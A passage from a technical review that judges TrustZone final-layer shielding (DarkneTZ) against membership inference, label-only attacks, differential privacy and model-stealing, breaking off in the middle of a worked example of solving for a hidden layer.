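Mazzone and colleagues found a much larger gap between the last two layers. They wanted to let several organisations train a network together while encrypting only the parts that leak the most, so they ran the attack by Nasr and colleagues on each layer separately. Their networks consisted of dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. The network for Purchase100, a task of sorting customers into 100 groups by what they have bought, had four hidden layers. The network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had two, with 30 and 20 outputs.

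| Network and data | Attack using the second-to-last layer's output | Attack using the last layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 (Nasr and colleagues) | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Dense network, Purchase100 (Mazzone and colleagues) | 55.12% | 90.10% |
| Dense network, MNIST (Mazzone and colleagues) | 50.81% | 64.49% |

If the last layer had been hidden in the two dense networks, an attacker using this method could have done little better than guess. Mazzone and colleagues calculate that encrypting one layer reduced the leak on MNIST by a factor of 17.8. They compare how far the attack's accuracy lies above 50%, which is 14.49 points for the last layer and 0.81 for the one before it. The factor is unstable because the second number is so small. If the second accuracy had been 51.5% instead of 50.81%, the factor would have been less than 10. The drop of almost 14 points describes the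 result better.

These networks are also unlike the ones that most apps use. Mazzone and colleagues trained some of them on only part of the available data, because a network with few training records memorises more and is easier to attack. The MNIST network showed a clear leak only after about 90 rounds of training. The researchers also used the mean squared error instead of the usual loss for classifiers. The networks differ from AlexNet in so many ways that it is impossible to say which difference made the last layer stand out. Because the same attack gave such different results on the two kinds of network, a provider could not assume either result for their own model without testing it.

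More recent work on convolutional networks provides evidence that depth matters even without the loss. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that give customers a network's activations instead of its predictions. Its attacks used only the activations from one convolutional layer at a time, and were consistently more accurate for deeper layers. This supports the idea that later layers are more specific to the training records. It also means that the deepest exposed layer, next to the hidden part, is likely to be the attacker's best source.

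### Signs that earlier layers hold the training data too

Mo and colleagues had already found a more mixed pattern in a 2019 precursor to DarkneTZ. They used a measure based on generalisation error, the difference between a network's performance on training records and on new ones, rather than an attack's success. Taken one at a time, the last layers held more information about the training data than the first, but the neurons of convolutional layers could expose more than those of fully connected layers, such as AlexNet's final one. This does not contradict the attack experiments, because a ranking by how much each neuron exposes need not match a ranking by how much an attacker can learn from a whole layer. It does weaken the case for shielding only the final linear layer.

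Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *TensorShield*, a later system that shields selected parts of a network, based on attacks on four image-classification networks. They write that protecting only the final classifier is often enough against membership inference in the simpler networks. In the more complex ones, the parts just before the classifier also contained substantial membership information, and hiding the classifier was not enough. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the gap between their method and shielding a network's deep or shallow layers widened from MobileNetV2, the simplest of the four, to VGG16, the most complex.

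To find out which parts leak, they compare how the gradients and activations are distributed for members ($P$) and for non-members ($Q$), using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(Q \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if members and non-members look exactly alike and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They found that a layer with a result below 0.1 usually made no difference to the attack. For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on STL-10, they therefore hid the activations of only the last two parts. So even here most of the leak was near the end of the network, though not only in the final classifier.

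Leino and Fredrikson concluded that every layer contributes to the leak of membership information. They attacked a LeNet with two convolutional and two dense layers, first through each layer separately and then through all of them together. On every dataset, the combined attack did substantially better than the best single-layer attack. On MNIST, its advantage over guessing was greater than the sum of the single-layer attacks' advantages.

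Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra layers added almost nothing, perhaps because the two attacks use the layers differently. All the gradients in the AlexNet experiment contain the same $p - e_y$, so a second layer's gradients mostly repeat what the attacker has already learned. Leino and Fredrikson instead look for unusual features such as the pink background, which can differ from layer to layer.

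Other researchers have studied where a network stores what it has memorised, without attacking the network. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Baldock and colleagues, who looked for the earliest layer from which they could predict a training record's label. For mislabelled records, it was one of the last few layers. Baldock and colleagues concluded that early layers generalise and later ones memorise.

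Maini and colleagues came to a different conclusion after tests on three sets of small images. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, which the network could learn only by memorising it. In one test, they reset a single layer of a fully trained network to its state at an earlier stage of training. Resetting the final layers had little effect on how often the network gave the memorised labels. The layers that mattered most for these labels varied between networks, and were generally the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

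In another test, they erased one layer and retrained it using only the correctly labelled images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the new layer had not been trained on them. The memorized information must therefore have been stored elsewhere in the network. They also found that whether the network memorized a particular image depended on a small number of neurons, often around five, scattered over several layers.

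A wrong label is an extreme case, and these experiments did not include membership inference. Most members have correct labels, and an attack may succeed on them even if the network has not memorised them in this way. The new final layer also learned from the other 90% of the training images, which an outsider would not have. Still, if a replacement layer brings back what the rest of the network has memorised, an attacker with enough suitable photographs might train one and use its scores instead of those from the hidden layer.

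### Language models

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a language model's layer contains from what the model's output reveals. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each layer to tell training texts (members) from other texts (non-members). They report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5.

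The final layer did not give the strongest signal in either Qwen2-7B or Tulu 3. In Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, the AUROC rose sharply in the early layers and peaked at 0.78 around layer 20. The members in this test were older texts than the non-members, so a probe could succeed by recognising the period. Dai and colleagues checked for this with a classifier given only the words, and the probe did substantially better than the classifier. The signal was much weaker in Tulu 3. On one of two collections of training conversations, the AUROC reached 0.57 in the middle layers and 0.605 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped in the final one.

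They also compared two ways of predicting the next piece of text from a layer's activation. One uses a probe trained for that layer, and the other sends the activation straight through the model's own output step:

$$D(l) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}(l), \qquad U(l) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{output}}(l)$$

Each $L$ is an average loss, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss of a baseline that predicts using only how common each piece of text is. $D$ therefore measures how much useful information a probe can find in layer $l$, and $U$ measures how much of it the model's output step can already use. In the original model, $D$ was positive from the early layers on, while $U$ started below zero and caught up only in later layers.

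Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a set of maths problems with worked solutions and measured how much more each quantity changed for those problems than for others. In the deep layers, the difference was 0.042 for $D$ and 0.182 for $U$. Training on a problem added a little information about its solution to the activations, but changed what came out through the output step much more. This resembles AlexNet, where the final layer makes information from earlier layers easier to use.

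The same experiments show a limit to attacks that rely on the loss. After two rounds of fine-tuning on the solutions, a loss-based attack had an AUROC of 0.908. When Dai and colleagues instead trained the model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it the solutions, the AUROC stayed at 0.494. This training still changed the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had practised and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. An attack can use the loss to identify a training record only if training has fitted the model to that record's own text or label, as it does in an ordinary image classifier.

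Attackers can also use signals inside a language model that do not depend on the loss. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention, the numbers that determine how much each piece of text influences the others, and reports better results than earlier attacks on several models with public weights. A model computes attention in many layers, so shielding only the last ones would leave most of these numbers in the normal world. Layer 20 of Qwen2-7B, where the probe did best, would also stay there. To train such a probe, an attacker would need some texts they know were in the training set and some they know were not, but would not need the model's final layer.

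## Whether hiding the last layer and the scores stops membership inference

Mo and colleagues tested final-layer shielding against the attack by Nasr and colleagues and report that hiding a single layer made the attack no better than guessing. But the attacker still has the activations of the exposed layers and whatever answer the app returns, and both are more useful to the attacker than the experiment suggests.

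### Hiding layers from the front and from the back

Mo and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-110, each trained once on CIFAR-100 and once on ImageNet Tiny. They took the three CIFAR-100 networks from a public collection and trained the other three themselves. The attacker knew half of each dataset, which for CIFAR-100 meant 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members, as in the experiment by Nasr and colleagues.

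Mo and colleagues moved layers into TrustZone's secure world one at a time, working forwards from the first layer in one series of tests and backwards from the last layer in another. When the first layers were protected, the attacker could still use the output and the activations and gradients of the remaining layers. When the last layers were protected, the attacker had only activations while the phone made predictions, and activations and gradients while it fine-tuned the network.

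They measured the attack's precision (the share of records it labels as members that are members) and recall (the share of members it finds). The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%.

| Data and network | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on test photographs | Attack precision, nothing hidden | Attack precision with DarkneTZ |
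|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet Tiny, AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet Tiny, VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet Tiny, ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Hiding layers starting from the front did not significantly change the attack's precision, whereas hiding only the last layer reduced it to about 50%. This fits the earlier finding that the attack depends on the scores, which remain available until the last layer is hidden.

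The ImageNet Tiny networks add little evidence because they had hardly overfitted, and the attack's precision on them was only 54 to 57% before Mo and colleagues hid anything. The evidence that the defence works therefore rests on three networks and one dataset.

### Why the attack may have failed

The attacker in this experiment read the exposed layers but did not try to replace the missing one. Someone who knows 25,000 training photographs and their classes could run them through the five exposed layers of AlexNet and train a new final layer on the activations. The new layer would produce approximate scores, which they could use to compute an approximate loss and gradients. Zhang and colleagues later attacked DarkneTZ with a surrogate model and did clearly better than chance. The 51.1% therefore applies to an attacker who uses the activations as they are.

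Even for that attacker, the figure is surprisingly low, given that Nasr and colleagues reached 74.1% from the output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer alone. They measured accuracy rather than precision, but this cannot explain the difference. If $t$ is the share of members that an attack calls members and $f$ is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members, then on a balanced test

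$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{t}{t + f}.$$

An accuracy of 74.1% means that $t - f = 0.482$. Precision is then at least 65.9%, with the minimum at $t = 1$ and $f = 0.518$.

The fine-tuning results are just as hard to explain. Mo and colleagues found that about as much membership information leaked during fine-tuning as during prediction, even though fine-tuning also gives the attacker gradients. Nasr and colleagues' attack reached 74.6% accuracy using the gradients of the fifth layer alone.

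It is also unclear which layer Mo and colleagues hid. They call it the output layer, which may mean only the softmax, as in their performance tests. If they hid only the softmax, the attacker could have computed every score from the numbers $z$.

A likely explanation is that the attack network learned badly from activations. Mo and colleagues found that its precision was much higher than its recall, which suggests a problem with its training. They attribute this to the attacker's training data, which contained more members than non-members. But an attack trained on five members for every non-member should classify too many records as members, which raises recall and lowers precision.

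These results don't prove that every network's activations reveal which examples it was trained on. In the dense networks that Mazzone and colleagues attacked, the second-to-last layer revealed almost nothing about membership. But that failure doesn't rule out other attacks, and a very similar one had already succeeded against AlexNet.

### One class, five classes or all of them

Mo and colleagues also tested protecting only the output, leaving the attacker access to all the other layers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, they returned the top class, the top five classes, or all classes, in each case with confidence scores. The attack's precision was around 50% in all three settings.

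The paper later describes the same options differently. The top class still comes with its score, but the top five and the full list come with ranks instead of scores. This changes how much the attacker learns, because a rank shows only that "fox" came ahead of "wolf", while a score shows whether the network was 98% or 40% sure.

If the app returned all 100 scores, the defence would have hidden nothing useful to the attacker. This experiment left all the weights exposed, so the attacker could compute the loss and every gradient. An attack using the same information had a precision of 84.7% on the undefended AlexNet.

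Attackers don't need the weights if they have the scores. Nasr and colleagues reached 74.6% accuracy on AlexNet from the final layer's output alone. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports 88.1% for an attack that used the scores from a different network for CIFAR-100.

So either the app didn't return all the scores, or the attack failed to use them. Mo and colleagues write that DarkneTZ normalises the output to control the leak, but the softmax already normalises it in the usual sense, by making the scores add up to 1. Their result therefore doesn't justify letting an app return all the scores. The released code returns only the top class, which is a much stricter setting.

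### What the predicted class gives away

A classifier has to tell its user something, and the predicted class is enough for a crude attack. The attacker answers "member" whenever the network classifies a photograph correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack and credit it to Yeom and colleagues. On a balanced test, its success depends only on the network's accuracy on training photographs, $A_{\text{train}}$, and on new ones, $A_{\text{test}}$:

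$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{A_{\text{train}}}{A_{\text{train}} + A_{\text{test}}}$$

The accuracies that Mo and colleagues report are enough to calculate both for their six networks.

| Data and network | Gap attack, accuracy | Gap attack, precision | Precision reported with DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 76.6% | 68.8% | 51.1% |
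| CIFAR-100, VGG-7 | 60.6% | 57.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 63.6% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet Tiny, AlexNet | 54.4% | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet Tiny, VGG-7 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet Tiny, ResNet-110 | 54.0% | 53.4% | 50.2% |

In every row, the gap attack, which uses only the predicted class and the correct class of each photograph, does better than the attack that Mo and colleagues used against DarkneTZ. It needs no weights, activations or known members. Moving more layers into TrustZone would not weaken it, because the app would still return the same classes. Even with all of AlexNet in TrustZone, an attacker could therefore reach at least 76.6% accuracy on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%.

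Zhang and colleagues nevertheless give 50.00% as the whole-model baseline for membership inference in all 12 combinations of network and dataset in their main results. Their baseline attacker starts from a public model and trains a surrogate on the victim's answers. They argue that this attacker can only guess because the public model contains no information about the private training records, but the victim's answers do contain such information. Twelve real measurements are also unlikely to all be exactly 50.00%, so the figure is probably an assumption, or the result of an attack that gave every record the same answer.

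### Measuring confidence without seeing the scores

The gap attack treats all correctly classified photographs alike. To tell them apart, an attacker needs to know how sure the network is of each one, which the scores would show. As a substitute for the scores, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a photograph before its predicted class changed.

The reason this works is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. It gives one class the score $h(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The decision boundary is where the two classes are equally likely, and the distance from a record $x$ on that class's side to the boundary is

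$$d(x) = \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Apart from the constant $\lVert w \rVert$, the distance and the score contain the same information. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected roughly the same to hold for deep networks, and tested it with an existing method called HopSkipJump:

1. The attacker starts from a picture that the network puts in a different class from the target photograph.
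2. They move it along the decision boundary, closer and closer to the target photograph, using only the predicted class to stay on the right side.
3. They take the remaining distance as an estimate of $d(x)$, or set it to zero if the network misclassified the photograph to begin with.
4. They answer "member" if the distance is above a threshold, which they have chosen using a shadow model.

Simpler versions add random noise to the record, or shift a photograph by a few pixels or rotate it by a few degrees, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. The table gives the accuracy of the boundary attack for the two image datasets and of the noise attack for the others, all on balanced tests.

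| Data | Gap attack | Attack using the scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas, hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase, shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location, places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult, census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the scores lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most about four percentage points, and on two datasets the label-only attack did better than the one that used scores. The networks were easy targets, though, because Choquette-Choo and colleagues followed earlier work in training them on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, every attack they tried grew weaker as the training set grew. The results show that labels can replace scores on networks where membership inference works, which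 may not be every network.

They also tested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores without changing the predicted class. It reduced the score-based attack to 50.0% but left the label-only attacks almost unaffected. They call this kind of defence "confidence masking", and it can make a network look private if it is tested only with attacks that use scores. They recommend comparing other attacks with the gap attack. If an attack does significantly worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably only masked the scores. By this standard, the near-chance precision reported for DarkneTZ is little evidence of how private the network is.

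Li and Zhang (2020) reached similar results independently in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. For their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average distance to the boundary was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Their version of the boundary attack needs no shadow model. The attacker instead generates images of random pixels, which cannot be members, and sets the threshold from those images' distances to the boundary.

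Li and Zhang also describe a transfer attack. The attacker collects similar photographs, has the target network label them, and trains a shadow model on the labelled photographs. The attacker then runs the photograph being tested through the shadow model and answers "member" if the loss is low. The shadow model was trained on neither the members nor the non-members, but the members still tended to have lower losses, so labels alone can transfer membership information from one network to another. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the transfer attack reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack.

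### Queries cost little on one's own phone

The boundary attack needs many predictions. Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries per record, and Li and Zhang found little improvement beyond that number. With only 131 queries, Li and Zhang's attack had an AUROC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100.

A cloud service might detect thousands of almost identical pictures or charge for them, but a phone's owner can submit them on their own device, and DarkneTZ has no query limit. At 0.1 seconds per prediction, roughly what Mo and colleagues measured for VGG-7 in the normal world, 2,500 queries would take about four minutes. A limit enforced by the trusted application would slow this down, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues beat the gap attack by four points with fewer than 100 queries.

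Final-layer shielding might even make the attack easier. The attacker can write any 256 numbers into the buffer that feeds AlexNet's hidden layer, so they can alter the activation directly instead of the photograph. The hidden layer is linear, and the distance from an activation to the boundary between the predicted class $y$ and another class $k$ is exactly

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert W_y - W_k \rVert},$$

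where $W_y$ and $W_k$ are the hidden weights for the two classes. The relation that is only approximate for a whole deep network is therefore exact for the part that DarkneTZ hides. With every layer in TrustZone, the attacker could alter only the photograph.

### When an average hides a few certain cases

The results so far count every answer equally, however confident the attacker is, which can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose an attack rates 10,000 people, half of them members, by how likely they are to be in the training data. It gives the same near-certain rating to 100 members and, by mistake, five non-members, and its ratings of everyone else are no better than chance. The attacker can set a strict threshold that labels only these 105 people as members, or a loose one that also includes half of the others.

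| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members accused | 100 of 5,000 | 2,550 of 5,000 |
| Non-members accused | 5 of 5,000 | 2,503 of 5,000 |
| True-positive rate | 2% | 51% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Precision | 95% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy | 51.0% | 50.5% |

Accuracy is close to 50% in both columns. At the loose threshold, precision is 50.5%, the figure that Mo and colleagues report for VGG-7 on CIFAR-100. At a stricter threshold, the same attack can expose 100 people with 95% precision. A single pair of precision and recall figures cannot rule out this kind of exposure.

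Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, that is, the share of members it identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. This has become common practice. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) uses false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% for its main results, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the AUROC as supplementary because it includes high false-positive rates, which matter less for privacy.

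Some people are also at greater risk than others. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained many networks, each with a 50% chance of having a given record in its training data, so they could calculate both rates for each record separately. They found that a record's vulnerability was closely related to how hard it was to learn. An unusual melanoma picture might therefore be easy to identify as a training record even if the average patient's picture is not.

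A low loss alone is weak evidence that a particular person's record was in the training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) explains that some records are easy to predict even for a network that never trained on them, and an attack that ignores this wrongly labels many non-members as members. LiRA, a well-known attack by Carlini and colleagues, instead compares the network's score for a record with the scores from shadow models trained with and without that record. This can take a lot of computation, and the same review cites work in which LiRA with only two shadow models did little better than guessing. LiRA needs the network's scores, so hiding the softmax blocks it unless the attacker can rebuild the final layer.

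### Newer attacks with few false alarms

The early label-only attacks found few members when false positives had to be rare. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, and the best found 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Some non-members also lie far from the decision boundary, so a single threshold for all photographs always misclassifies some of them as members.

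Peng and colleagues propose OSLO, an attack that adjusts the test to each photograph. The attacker trains several networks on similar photographs of their own. They then alter the target photograph step by step until one of these networks, which was not trained on it, no longer gives the correct class a high confidence score. They submit the altered photograph to the target network once. If the target network still outputs the correct class, the photograph was probably in its training set.

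| Attack on ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier label-only attack | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| OSLO | 6.7% | 18.9% |

Peng and colleagues tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that one non-member was misclassified as a member. The 6.7% could easily have been different with another sample. The results at 1% are based on ten false positives and are somewhat more reliable. OSLO also requires the attacker to have a suitable collection of photographs. In this experiment, the attacker had 25,000 from the same source as the training set.

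Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, also compare each record with itself. They blend the target photograph into a plain white image in equal steps and note how far they get before the predicted class changes. They do the same on shadow models trained without the photograph. If these give an average distance $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and the target network gives the distance $d$, the membership score is

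$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score near 1 means that the target holds on to the correct class for much longer than networks that never saw the photograph.

The new method moves every photograph towards the same white image, so it doesn't have to search for the nearest point on the boundary. In one example by Li and colleagues, that search still ranked a member and a non-member in the wrong order after 500 queries. The new method needs 5 to 30 queries per photograph, and in some cases it found more than ten times as many members as earlier attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the standard version, the attacker must first have the target network label 20,000 photographs for training the shadow models, but only once.

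*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) uses the target's labels to train a surrogate model and then runs the whole attack on the surrogate. For the Purchase, Location and Texas datasets, it reports that membership inference was within 1% as accurate on the surrogate as on the target. The attack used about as many queries to the target as earlier attacks would use to test 1% of the training records. The paper describes records close to the decision boundary as members, whereas the other label-only papers treat records far from it as members, so the details of the attack need checking. The finding that a surrogate reveals membership in the target's training data agrees with the results of Li and Zhang's transfer attack.

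How much these attacks reveal about one person also depends on how common members are among the people the attacker tests. Balanced tests assume one in two. If only one in 100 is a member, 10,000 candidates include 100 members and 9,900 others:

| Attack | Members accused | Non-members accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack on AlexNet | 97 | 4,346 | 2% |
| OSLO at 1% false positives | 19 | 99 | 16% |
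| OSLO at 0.1% false positives | 7 | 10 | 40% |

The gap attack is the most accurate attack on AlexNet that needs only a single label and no preparation, yet here it is almost useless against an individual. OSLO finds far fewer members, but the records it flags are much more likely to be members. For the hospital in the earlier example, an attacker who already suspects a particular patient is more worrying, because the odds of membership before the attack are then much higher than one in 100.

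### How differential privacy differs

All these attacks work because the network behaves differently on records it was trained on. TrustZone hides some of the ways to observe that difference but leaves it in place. To reduce the difference itself, the provider can train the network with differential privacy, which usually means limiting how much any single record can contribute to each gradient step and adding random noise.

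A training method $T$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

For membership inference, take $D$ to be the training set with a particular patient and $D'$ the one without, and let $S$ be all the models for which an attack would call that patient a member. The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate for that patient, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

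$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

This limit holds for every record and every attack, including future ones, even if the attacker can read all the weights. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon = 2$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.74%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer rules out any true-positive rate at that false-positive rate. Known attacks may still fail there, but the guarantee does not ensure that they will.

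Unlike differential privacy, shielding the final layers gives no formal guarantee. Its protection depends on which attacks exist, what the app returns and whether TrustZone stays secure. If someone extracts the hidden layer from one phone, the training records lose that protection everywhere, whereas a differentially private network would keep its guarantee.

Differential privacy lowers accuracy. Mo and colleagues cite earlier results for a three-layer network on MNIST, where accuracy dropped by 5% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and by 10% at $\varepsilon = 2$. On CIFAR-10, the drop at high noise levels was about 20%. DarkneTZ leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and Mo and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. But DarkneTZ's privacy is less well established, because differential privacy limits every possible attack, while DarkneTZ was shown to stop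 only one.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that differentially private networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones only when $\varepsilon$ was above 100, where the guarantee means practically nothing. Of the defences they tested, only differential privacy and a very strong penalty on large weights consistently weakened label-only attacks, and both made the networks noticeably less accurate. Oksuz and colleagues likewise found that defences other than strong differential privacy had little effect on their attack.

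Other ways to reduce overfitting can make some attacks stronger. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on shifted copies of its training photographs as well as the originals, its accuracy on new photographs rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The boundary attack became weaker, as expected, but an attack that submitted shifted copies became stronger because the network had been trained on those copies too.

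The best compromise in their tests was to start from a network trained on non-private photographs and then fine-tune it with differential privacy. The network has already learned general features, so the noise affects only what it learns from the private records. This reduced the leak with little loss of accuracy. A provider could still put the final layer of such a network in TrustZone to hide the scores from the phone's owner, but the guarantee for the people in the private training data would no longer depend on it.

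## How protecting the weights differs from protecting the training data

A provider who trains a network with differential privacy could publish every weight and still keep the guarantee to the people in the training data. The provider would also have given the model away. "Protecting the model" can mean any of three things:

- keeping the parameter values secret, so that outsiders cannot read the weights and biases
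- preventing a working copy, meaning another network that does the same task about as well
- preventing inference about the training records, such as membership inference

### Cases where one kind of protection fails and another holds

The language services attacked in *Thieves of Sesame Street* kept their parameters secret, but the researchers still made working copies. Each service used a version of BERT, a public language model, fine-tuned for a task such as answering questions. The researchers sent each service random sequences of words and trained their own BERT on the outputs. They spent less than $400 on queries and needed none of the original training data.

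In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's older language models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They had real parameter values but no working copy of either model, because the other layers remained secret.

Keeping the weights secret does not guarantee privacy for the training records, since the gap attack works even with all of AlexNet in TrustZone. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how training data can be private when the weights are not, using the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method satisfies differential privacy perfectly, but anyone can work out the weights from a few queries.

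The aims are still connected, because a stolen model makes it easier to attack the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a classifier that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face using only queries to the model, but needed about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the classifier with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer.

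### What Mo and colleagues mean by model privacy

Mo and colleagues mostly use "model privacy" to mean the privacy of the training data that a network might reveal. Their section on model privacy risks describes how networks memorise training records, and they measure a layer's sensitivity by how well membership inference works on it. When they list other attacks that DarkneTZ might stop, they name two that reconstruct training data. Their introduction mentions that an attacker might target the confidentiality of the model itself, but they did not test model theft.

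On this reading, the title matches the experiments. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that DarkneTZ prevents theft, though a provider could easily read the title that way.

### How much of the network stays readable

ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its final layer, which has 1,000 classes and therefore

$$2{,}048 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 2{,}049{,}000$$

parameters. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, a system that runs part of a network on encrypted data, give a total of 25.56 million for the version they use. Shielding the final layer hides 8% of these and leaves 92% readable.

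| Network | Parameters in the final linear layer | Parameters in total | Share left readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 100 classes | 25,700 | about 2.5 million | 99% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 2,049,000 | 25.56 million | 92% |
| Darknet Reference, 1,000 classes | 1,025,000 | about 7 million | 85% |
| MobileNetV3-Large, 1,000 classes | 1,281,000 | 5.48 million | 77% |

Shielding the final layer hides the largest share of a network's parameters when the network is compact and has many classes. MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, passes 1,280 numbers to its final layer. With 1,000 classes, that layer holds almost a quarter of the parameters. If the same network only distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs, the final layer would have 2,562 parameters, less than 0.1% of the total.

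These figures assume that the provider shields the final linear layer, not just the softmax.

The share of weights an attacker can read is a poor measure of what the company loses. Many companies start from a public network, leave its weights unchanged and train only a new final layer. In that case, the exposed 92% was already public, and the hidden 8% contains everything the company added. If the company trained the whole network on its own data, the exposed layers contain much of what that training added.

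Exposed layers can also be very useful to a thief when they don't work on their own. Wei and colleagues hid selected neurons in the first two layers of a network and exposed the rest, which could no longer classify photographs accurately. After training with 5,000 queries, copies that started from the exposed weights were 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than copies of a fully protected network. This experiment hid the start of the network rather than the end, so the figure doesn't apply to DarkneTZ.

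### Solving for the hidden layer

A final linear layer is unusually easy to reconstruct. The attacker can read its input in the normal world, where the exposed layers compute it. Call this activation $h$ and suppose it has $d$ numbers. If $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the hidden weights and bias for class $i$, the score for that class is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h + b_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}.$$

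The sum in the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker divides one score by another. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j).$$

If the app returns all the scores, the attacker knows the left side and $h$. The unknowns are $d$ differences between weights and one difference between biases, so $d+1$ queries are enough, provided the resulting equations are linearly independent. The same queries work for all classes, because each answer includes every score.

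Suppose the shielded layer receives only two numbers and has two classes, fox and wolf. Its weights are $(2, 1)$ for fox, with a bias of 0, and $(1, -1)$ for wolf, with a bias of 1. The attacker knows none of this and submits three photographs.

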